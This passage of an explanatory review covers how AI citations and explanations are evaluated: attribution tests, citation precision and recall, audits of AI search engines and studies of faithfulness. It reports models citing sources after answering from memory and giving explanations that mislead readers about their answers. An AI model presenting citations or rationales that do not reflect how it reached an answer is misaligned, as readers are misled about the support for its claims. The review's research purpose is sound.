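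Seventeen unpaid volunteers, most of them students, tested the explanations. In the first part, they saw six of CoExVQA's answers, four right and two wrong. They accepted 88% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of about 2.5. This is much better than in the SQuAD study, but with only two wrong answers, the result depends heavily on how obvious those mistakes were. Some of the system's mistakes are very obvious, such as an example in the paper where the rectangle contains no readable text.

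In the second part, Indrehus and colleagues hid the system's answers and asked people to answer six more questions using the heatmap and rectangle. People found the right answer on 88% of the questions the system had got right and 15% of those it had got wrong. Their average confidence was 6.4 out of 7 for the first group and 3.4 for the second.

Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the explanations contain enough information to recover the answer when the system is right, and do not create false confidence when it is wrong. The 88% is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could also see the document and might have found the answer without the highlights, which no group tried to do. The 15% does not show that people noticed the system's mistakes either, since someone who copied a wrong answer from the rectangle would also count as not finding the right one. Their lower confidence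 suggests that many had doubts, but confidence varied widely from person to person.

People rated the rectangle more highly than the heatmap. They gave 6 out of 7 to the statement that the rectangle helped them check whether the answer was supported, but only 3.7 to the statement that the heatmap matched where they would have looked. Rating the second statement practically means applying explanation confirmation bias, because a heatmap can be faithful without matching where a person would look.

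## Judging whether a cited source supports the answer

A citation sends readers to another source, such as a web page, which they can compare with the answer, whereas a rectangle on a page shows them where to look in a document they already have. In a 2021 study, trained raters agreed about nine times out of ten on whether a source supported a text. In a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, raters found full support for only about half of the sentences. Even when a source supports the answer, the citation does not show that the answer came from that source.

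### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test of groundedness called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s passes the test if a reader would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source.

A sentence from a conversation is often unclear on its own. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". To check this reply against a source, a reader must know who "he" is and which date is meant. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to the sentence's *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but makes sense without the conversation. In this example, the explicature is "George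 Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released."

In full, a sentence s is attributable if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies one or more sources P along with s.
2. A reader can interpret s in its context, which consists of the preceding conversation and the time t.
3. The explicature of s is a standalone proposition, which means a declarative sentence that is clear once the time is known.
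4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P" followed by the explicature, as understood at time t.

The time matters because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 but is true now. The third condition excludes questions and commands. The fourth condition leaves the level of confidence open, so two studies that use AIS can set different standards.

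### What the raters did

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, trained for the task, applied the test to answers in conversations, summaries of news articles and descriptions of tables. Five of them judged each item. The language models that wrote the texts date from about 2017 to 2021.

Raters first saw the conversation and the answer, without the source, and decided whether they could understand everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source because people who can see it use it to work out what an unclear pronoun must mean, and then do not notice that the answer was unclear.

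If the answer was clear, raters saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the answer. The instructions told them to read as carefully as a proofreader and to try putting "according to the document" in front of the answer. An answer failed if any part of it was missing from the source, if it changed a small detail, or if its wording was misleading. Raters also had to ignore whether the source was trustworthy and whether the answer was relevant to the question.

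Raters could flag an item instead of judging it, for example if the source required expert knowledge. One flagged source was a table of the chemical reactions in the Krebs cycle. The results are therefore little evidence of how well lay raters can check technical sources.

Pairs of raters agreed on attribution 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Agreement on whether a text was clear varied more, from an alpha of 0.91 for one set of conversations to 0.46 for news summaries.

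Agreement with experts was lower. The experts were two of the paper's authors, who judged 50 conversational answers and agreed on a verdict for each. Individual raters matched the experts' verdicts on attribution 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.54. Most of the disagreements involved vague texts, which the experts tended to reject and the raters tended to accept. Raters who are all lenient in the same way will agree with each other, so high agreement among them does not show that their standard is strict enough.

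The test does detect large differences. Rashkin and colleagues compared models given the source document with models given only the conversation. Among the answers that raters could understand, the source supported about 87% of those from models given the document and 22% to 25% of those from models without it.

Checking whether a source supports an answer is slow but gets faster with practice. Raters spent an average of 137 seconds on each conversational answer at the start of the main study and 73 seconds at the end. News summaries still took them more than four minutes each.

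### Hard cases

Most of these examples come from the paper or its rater instructions. The example of the wrong opening year is invented, and the cycling example comes from a later study.

| Case | Statement | Source | Attributable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but unsupported | The New York subway opened in late 1904 | Gives the year 1904 only | No |
| False but supported | The New York subway opened in 1914 | Wrongly gives the year 1914 | Yes |
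| Partly supported | Six basketball players have each won the All-Star MVP award four times | Two have won it four times and the others three times | No |
| Needs arithmetic | Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out | Gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release (November 1968) | Yes |
| Needs arithmetic and background knowledge | The *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes | Gives 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, by title | Debatable |
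| Supported jointly | Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol | One source for each benefit | Yes, if judged together |

The source doesn't support the first statement because it doesn't contain the word "late" or a month. A rater who knows that the subway did open in late 1904, on 27 October, may be tempted to accept the statement anyway. This mistake resembles belief bias.

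A false statement can pass the AIS test because source quality is checked separately. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader wants to do. AIS covers only the second, so a medical claim can pass if a small, outdated study fully supports it.

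The basketball answer counts as unsupported, although the source supports two of its six names. An answer with one wrong word gets the same verdict as one that is entirely made up, so some later studies add a middle category for partial support.

Background knowledge causes the most trouble. To accept the total of 558 minutes, a rater has to know that the three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Even a name can cause the same problem. One answer described a charity fund that John Mayer created. The source sentence about who created the fund called him only "mayer", although his full name appeared later in the passage. Raters accepted the answer, but the experts rejected it because the source might be about someone else. In a similar case about the politician Ann Veneman, three of the five raters said the source didn't support the answer.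 Neither side is clearly wrong, because readers differ in what they can fill in.

Joint support is easy to handle under AIS, since P can consist of several sources, but it causes problems when a study judges each citation separately. Neither of the cycling sources supports the whole sentence alone, so a strict rater would reject both citations even though together they fully support it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

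An answer with several sentences and citations needs a score for the whole. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use two:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

They treat each sentence as one statement. Every sentence about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A citation counts towards precision if it supports the whole sentence. It also counts if it supports part of the sentence, as long as the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Without this second rule, systems would lose points for combining sources.

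Suppose a system gives this answer, with a letter for each source:

- The New York subway opened in 1904 (A) and runs 24 hours a day (B).
- It has more stations than any other metro system (C, D).
- Most visitors find it easy to use.

Source A gives only the opening year, and B gives only the hours. C fully supports the second sentence, while D is about buses. The third sentence has no citation.

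The first two sentences are fully supported, so recall is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. A, B and C count as supporting citations and D does not, so precision is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Liu and colleagues also combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which is 71% here. HotpotQA does the same for supporting facts.

Now suppose that B doesn't mention the hours. The first sentence is no longer fully supported, so A stops counting toward precision too, although A hasn't changed. Recall drops to 33% and precision to 25%.

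Neither recall nor precision is enough on its own. A system that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If it cited only one source, for its safest sentence, it could have perfect precision, but readers would have no way to check the rest.

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues used these scores to audit Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, with answers collected in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 queries to each system, including Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test rated the answers. In a sample of 250 answers with three raters each, pairs of raters agreed more than 82% of the time on every kind of judgement.

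| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat often gave no citations, which lowers the average recall considerably. The other three systems average 65%. Recall may also be somewhat low because each sentence was judged only by the citations inside it. If a system put one citation at the end of a paragraph, the earlier sentences would have counted as unsupported.

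Raters found systems with higher precision less useful (the correlation was −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest that this is due to copying. Text copied from a web page is almost always supported by that page, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were well supported but of little use.

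The explanation is plausible, but a correlation across four systems is weak evidence. Two unrelated measures would correlate this strongly about 4% of the time, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The correlation between usefulness and recall is also much weaker, at about −0.53 when calculated separately from the averages in the table. And because the correlation compares whole systems, it doesn't show that within a system, the answers that seem more useful have worse citations.

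The ratings show that people can't tell from an answer's appearance how well its sources support it. Raters found YouChat's answers the most useful, though citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. They scored usefulness before checking any sources, as most readers would.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The European Broadcasting Union coordinated and the BBC led the largest recent audit that relies on human judges, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, in 14 languages. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports a sample of 2,709 answers from the free versions.

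The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The EBU and BBC report that sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other three assistants had them in less than 25%. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems, and the other three had them in about 17% of their answers on average.

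These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023. The journalists judged whole answers instead of sentences, and counted only problems they considered significant. They know the news well, which helps them notice subtle distortions. But they work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, and they knew they were auditing those assistants.

Other audits from 2025 also found poor sourcing. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news. *DeepTRACE* examined search engines and "deep research" tools, which read many sources and write long reports. It used a language model to judge the answers, after checking the model's agreement with human raters, and found that large fractions of statements had no support in the sources the systems listed. Newer models have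 since replaced many of the systems in these audits.

Deep research reports are harder to check because information passes through several stages. The rater guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describe a system where subordinate AI agents read sources and write short notes, and another agent writes the report from those notes. Raters compare each sentence with the notes and with a list of sources the agents verified. Each note numbers its references separately, so the same number can refer to different sources, and the citation for a sentence may be in an earlier paragraph. This method can show which stage introduced a mistake. But a sentence can match a note that misreports the web page, so a reader still has to open the page to check whether it supports the sentence.

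### People and models as judges

Because human checking is slow, researchers increasingly use language models as judges. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tested how well one such judge agrees with people. TREC is a long-running series of shared evaluations of search systems, and in RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) a language model writes an answer from documents retrieved by a search. The study covered 45 systems and 36 topics, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships.

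The judges compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and chose full support (1 point), partial support (0.5) or no support (0). Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. In the subway answer above, the first sentence scores 0.5 because A supports only half of it, the second scores 1 and the third scores 0. Weighted precision is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, and weighted recall is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 50%. Recall was 67% under the rules of Liu and colleagues, who give full credit when the cited passages together support a sentence.

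The human judges, trained by the US standards institute NIST, judged 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch for 22 topics. For the other 14 topics, they saw the label GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had given each of 4,165 pairs and could keep or change it.

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o chose full support, person chose none | 5.9% | 6.3% |
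| "No support" labels from people | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" labels from GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values in the table come from a separate calculation using the published label counts.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen, could explain the higher agreement. But the two conditions used different topics, and the 14 edited topics may have been easier. A visible label can also help people by prompting them to look again for a fact they missed. The most extreme disagreements were about as common in both conditions, so the judges still overruled GPT-4o when they saw a glaring mistake. The label seems to have mattered more in borderline cases.

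To find out who was right, Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. When the original judge had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. For edited labels, the figures were 52% and 37%. Many of the human labels that differed from GPT-4o's were therefore probably mistakes, but this evidence comes from one person, whose agreement with GPT-4o was also modest.

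The re-judging can't show how many errors anchoring caused, because it sampled only pairs where the judge and GPT-4o disagreed and so missed every wrong label that a judge kept. A proper test would randomly assign people to judge the same pairs with or without labels, include some deliberately wrong labels, and compare how often each group gives the wrong verdict. Until someone runs such a test, agreement between a model and people who edited its labels is poor evidence that the model is accurate.

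People and GPT-4o made different kinds of mistakes. People overlooked facts in the middle or at the end of a passage. One judge found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. People also sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not support it at all, perhaps because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as police and security specialists, or judged a sentence partially supported when the passage only shared its theme.

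A second language model is a poor check on the first. Llama 3.1 judged the same 537 disagreements and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Both models labelled about half of the pairs as partial support, while the original judges labelled 47% as no support and the independent person labelled 50% as full support. The two models may agree because both tend to choose the middle option.

The choice of judge had less effect on how systems ranked. Kendall's τ between the human and GPT-4o rankings was above 0.79 for both precision and recall. As with the automatic scores for explanations, a judge can rank systems fairly well and still be unreliable on individual sentences.

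The instructions given to a model judge can also change what counts as support. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses a model to judge citations in scientific answers. When only a cited paper's title is available, the model is told to count the citation as supporting if the title suggests the paper is likely to be relevant. A rater applying AIS would have to reject most such citations, because a title rarely contains the claim. Two systems with the same citation precision on different benchmarks may therefore differ greatly in how well their sources support their answers.

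### Support without influence

Even when a cited source fully supports the answer, the citation may be unfaithful if the model answered from memory and added the source afterwards, as in the Berlin example.

How the model reached a claim often doesn't matter to a reader who opens the source, since a passage that supports the claim does so either way. But a model that selects passages to match an answer from its memory can leave out the evidence against that answer. If one of five retrieved passages agrees with the answer and four contradict it, the model can cite only the one that agrees, and the reader sees a well-supported claim without learning about the other four. The model may also repeat an outdated answer after someone has corrected the source.

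To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 2024 model built to cite sources, added them to passages the model had not cited for those phrases, and asked the same question again. Adding a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated passage does not make the passage evidence for the answer, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the original answer had cited it for something else.

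The last figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would cite those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control, using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from 2024. When they added words to passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, the new answer cited 79% to 90% of those passages, compared with 100% without the added words. When they counted only citations attached to the same claim, as Wallat and colleagues aimed to do, adding the words had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

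The effect was 9% to 15% for relevant passages that the answer had not cited on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 3% on a set about web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

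These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, partly because Wallat and colleagues left out the 30% to 37% of cases where the phrase did not reappear. Including those cases would lower their figure to about 36% to 40%. The rest of the gap may be due to differences between the models, the added phrases or the instructions for citing.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model. Two were misled about as often as the original model, and one slightly more often. The training rewarded only correct answers, so it did not encourage better citations.

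Both experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the model answered from memory. It may have learned from the first article that Ledger plays the Joker, then chosen its citation by a separate, cruder process. The rates also come from altered passages, so they don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly where an answer comes from. They find a fact, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They change it to a false value throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages. If it repeats the original value, it must have relied on memory, because that value is no longer in the passages.

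Five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and one Llama 3.1 model, all from 2024, repeated the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases with a clear result. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest rate and the largest had the highest, probably because larger models remember more. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the presence of a citation about whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

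The rate rises as the new date gets further from the true one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Some of these cases probably reflect a model rejecting an absurd date, so they are weak evidence of how often it relies on memory when the passage is correct. The largest Qwen model openly objected in about a quarter of cases, giving both the date in the passage and the one it remembered.

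Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims from memory with a standard automatic check, a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. It did no better than chance. They had removed the original date from the passages, so none of the citations for claims from memory could support the claim. A careful human rater applying the "according to" test should have rejected them all, so the automatic check was at fault. Abbas and colleagues argue that any check of support must fail, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it. That is true in ordinary use, when memory and source agree, but not in this experiment.

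## Short rationales written by language models

Many systems justify an answer in a sentence or two without citing a source, so readers have to judge the rationale by what they already know. Raters often like such rationales, and in a 2021 study they frequently preferred GPT-3's to crowdworkers'. But when people had to use rationales to answer questions, fewer than one in five rationales led them to correct a wrong answer. How much people liked an explanation was also almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's other answers.

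### Preferences

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write rationales for answers in two tasks. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and SNLI requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 examples with rationales, then a new item with its correct answer for GPT-3 to explain. For 250 items per task, three crowdworkers compared GPT-3's rationale with one from an existing crowd-written collection.

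The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-3 won, followed by the share that the crowd-written rationale won. The rest were ties.

| Crowd-written collection | GPT-3 imitating crowd examples | GPT-3 imitating the researchers' examples | The same, with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (CommonsenseQA) | 45% to 20% | 79% to 7% | 94% to 3% |
| ECQA (CommonsenseQA) | 34% to 53% | 46% to 45% | 70% to 20% |
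| e-SNLI (SNLI) | 25% to 64% | 41% to 50% | 43% to 50% |

The filter is a second model, trained on crowdworkers' judgements of which rationales are acceptable, that picks the best of five attempts.

The rationales in CoS-E are easy to improve on. For example, its entire rationale for why applying for a job results in being employed is "being employed applying for job". ECQA is a better test, and raters preferred GPT-3's filtered rationales overall there too, but they hardly agreed on which ones were better than ECQA's (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05).

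Wiegreffe and colleagues told raters to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed with it, because the researchers themselves had found it hard to judge a rationale fairly when they disputed the answer. The study therefore can't show whether a good rationale makes a wrong answer more convincing. GPT-3 was also given the answers it explained, and it explained them equally well when it would have chosen a different answer, so its rationales are no evidence of how it answers questions.

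Small panels still compare explanations in this way. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), 12 people evaluated three explanations for each of 40 claims. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes this paper.

### True, grammatical and empty

In a second study, Wiegreffe and colleagues had raters judge each rationale separately. Raters first saw the rationale without the question and judged whether it was factual and grammatical. They then saw the question and answer and judged whether the rationale added new information, whether that information was relevant and sufficient, and whether the rationale was acceptable overall.

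One CommonsenseQA question asks what a person's bladder is immediately after peeing, and the answer is "empty". GPT-3's rationale was "After peeing, the bladder is empty." This is true and grammatical, so it would do well in the first step. But it only restates the question and answer, so a reader who doubted the answer would learn nothing from it. Wiegreffe and colleagues borrow a distinction between *validity* and *utility* from research on explanation. In those terms, the rationale is valid but lacks utility, because it doesn't meet anyone's need for information.

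GPT-3's rationales scored close to the maximum of 1 for grammar. For new information, they averaged 0.1 on both tasks, compared with 0.6 for the rationales in ECQA and 0.2 for those in e-SNLI. The lack of new information seemed to matter little to raters. Their judgments of whether a rationale was acceptable had a correlation of only 0.05 with new information, compared with 0.31 with grammar.

### Answering before and after

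In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether rationales help people answer questions. They avoided CommonsenseQA and SNLI because people already do better than models on such tasks and have little to learn from a rationale. They mostly used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?"

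Joshi and colleagues had crowdworkers answer a question, read a rationale that a model had written for its own answer, and answer again. The crowdworkers did not see the model's answer separately. Five people judged each rationale, and the majority answer counted. The researchers called a rationale *useful* if the majority was wrong before reading it and right afterwards, and *not useful* if the majority was wrong afterwards. If the majority was right both times, they called it *unsure*, because the rationale may or may not have helped.

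On StrategyQA, 18% of the rationales were classed as useful, 35% as not useful and 47% as unsure. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the figures were 15%, 55% and 30%. The table gives the StrategyQA results for each model. Its last row adds the useful and unsure shares.

| | GPT-3 | T5-3B | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 60% | 57% | 67% |
| Useful | 20% | 18% | 15% |
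| Unsure | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Not useful | 26% | 35% | 44% |
| Majority right after reading | 74% | 65% | 56% |

T5-Large answered the most questions correctly, but people answered least accurately when given its rationales, which more often contained false or irrelevant statements. With GPT-3's rationales, people were right more often than GPT-3 was. If they had always chosen the answer the rationale supported, they would have been right about 60% of the time, so they must have drawn on their own knowledge or on facts in the text.

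The 18% is hard to interpret. Rationales can only correct people who were wrong at first, and they did so on at least a third of the questions that the majority first got wrong. But "not useful" combines cases where people stayed wrong with cases where the rationale misled people who had been right. Depending on how many were misled, the rationales' overall effect on StrategyQA could be anywhere from a gain of 18 percentage points to a loss of 17. Some of the corrections may also come from second thoughts or lucky guesses, because nobody answered twice without a rationale.

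The instructions also urged people to use the rationales. In one example, someone doubted that surgery could prevent an existential crisis, then changed their mind after reading that surgery can help people find meaning. People might ignore such a rationale in ordinary use.

A rationale can be useful even when its facts are wrong. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a cultural movement of the 1920s. The rationale dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. Both dates are wrong, but they still lead to the right answer because they put the movement before his lifetime.

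### Which properties predicted help

Joshi and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the StrategyQA rationales on eight yes/no properties to find out what makes a rationale useful. The crowdworkers judged whether each rationale was grammatical, factually valid, free of irrelevant material and concise, and whether it gave new information, gave away the answer, supported the model's answer, and distinguished that answer from the alternative. Joshi and colleagues then fitted a mixed model like the one in the QED study.

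No single property of a rationale made much difference to whether it was useful. The estimated chance that a rationale was useful, converted from log-odds, was 37% if it was concise and 33% if it wasn't. The chance was lower for rationales that contained new information (33%) than for those that didn't (37%).

Among pairs of properties, the largest gain came from rationales that were grammatical and gave away the answer, with an estimated chance of 38%, compared with 33% for a rationale with none of the eight properties. But the coefficient for this pair is 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.55, so the gain could easily be random variation. The same is true of every other pair the paper lists.

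Joshi and colleagues conclude that six of the eight properties matter together, because a rationale with all six had about a 53% chance of being useful. This is weak evidence for any particular combination, because eight properties can combine in 256 ways and raters often disagreed about whether a rationale had a given property.

The model's accuracy and the rationale's similarity to a human-written one take less work to measure, but both were almost unrelated to whether the rationale helped.

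### Explanations that give away the answer

Forward simulation tests how well people can predict a model's answers from its explanations (the model's *simulatability*). A rationale that reveals the answer is a particular problem for this test. If people are asked to predict the model's answer to the same question the rationale explains, they may only need to find that answer in the text.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that an explanation *leaks* if a predictor can work out the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the question. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, and the options include "exhaustion". The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" leaks that option. They estimate that the human-written explanations in CoS-E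 leak about 85% of the time and those in e-SNLI about 97%. Leaking makes the plain test uninformative, though they do not consider it a fault in itself.

Their solution is to measure the gain from leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, then average the two:

gain = share of answers predicted with the explanation − share predicted without it

adjusted score = (gain from leaking explanations + gain from the others) ÷ 2

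Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the share of correct predictions from 70% to 100%, while the other 10 mislead and lower it from 70% to 50%. The average gain across all 100 is 25 points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (30 − 20) ÷ 2, or 5 points.

With one model's explanations for SNLI, the predictor was right 94% of the time, but the adjusted score was −16 points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the predictor. Human-written explanations had adjusted scores of about 4 points on SNLI and 15 on CommonsenseQA. A drawback of the adjustment is that when 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% account for half of the score.

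The predictor was a language model. Three of the researchers did the same prediction task by hand for 600 items, and their scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29).

Hase and colleagues also collected 902 crowd ratings of explanations on a five-point scale. The adjusted score did not predict these ratings. The best predictor was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Explanations that did were rated 0.2 to 0.3 points higher. The effect is small, but it means raters give explanations some credit just for stating the answer.

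### Predicting answers to new questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoid the simplest form of leakage by asking people to predict the model's answers to different but related questions, called counterfactuals. For example, GPT-4 answered yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but it answered no. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it misleads readers about how GPT-4 will answer the related question.

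For each explanation of a StrategyQA answer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions. Crowdworkers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using their own knowledge only for what the explanation left out. They set aside questions that it did not settle. Precision is then

precision = follow-up answers that match the prediction ÷ follow-up questions that the explanation settles

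If people could use the BLT explanation to predict GPT-4's answers to six of ten follow-up questions, and five of those predictions were correct, the explanation's precision would be 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

Average precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It made no clear difference whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer. (The explanations written first were short, unlike the long reasoning traces of later models.)

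About 80% is modest for yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were equally hard, someone who knew the right answers could predict the models' answers about 76% of the time without reading any explanation. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predict without explanations.

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were, and compared these ratings with precision across four explanations of the same answer. The correlation was about 0.02, while different raters' plausibility scores correlated at almost 0.4. Precision was measured with only a handful of follow-up questions, and the resulting noise pulls any correlation towards zero, but a strong relation would still have shown up. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that training models to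 write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more predictive.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing comparison by asking 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the two-point rise in accuracy as an improvement, but with 700 predictions in each phase, it could easily be due to chance. Any real gain in accuracy was far too small to justify the rise in confidence.

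The type of follow-up question affected people's accuracy much more than the explanation did. Without explanations, people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a word like "all" to "some", and 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original question. Many people assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again, which works well when the follow-up is almost a paraphrase of the original. A study's choice of follow-up questions can therefore largely determine how useful explanations appear.

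### What a correct prediction shows about faithfulness

A failed prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that explains an answer with "Omnivores can use chopsticks". People would expect it to answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the model wrongly treats pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer no, which is consistent with its explanation. Language models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives as a reason not to treat a single run as decisive.

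A correct prediction of a model's answer does not prove that the model's explanation is faithful, since the prediction may rest on common knowledge that the reader and the model share. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. If explanations helped only by stating common knowledge, both should help equally.

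They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who may have heart disease. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalised gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models, even stronger ones. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about the model that wrote them, but it doesn't show that they describe how the model reached its answer.

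For between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five predictors then made a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved.

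It is unclear how far these gains carry over to human readers. In Hong and Roth's experiment, language models gained much more from explanations than people did, and a model's yes/no prediction matched a person's only about 60% of the time.

### When raters agree

Some studies measure both accuracy and whether explanations make raters agree more. In one, *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a system answered questions about Covid-19 with passages from public health websites. Crowdworkers rated the answers and explained what was good or bad about them, and the researchers trained BART, a 2019 language model, to write similar explanations.

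To test these rationales, researchers showed 60 answers to four groups of crowdworkers, giving each group different explanations. Two people in each group judged whether each answer was correct, partially correct or incorrect. Agreement is the correlation between the two people's judgements.

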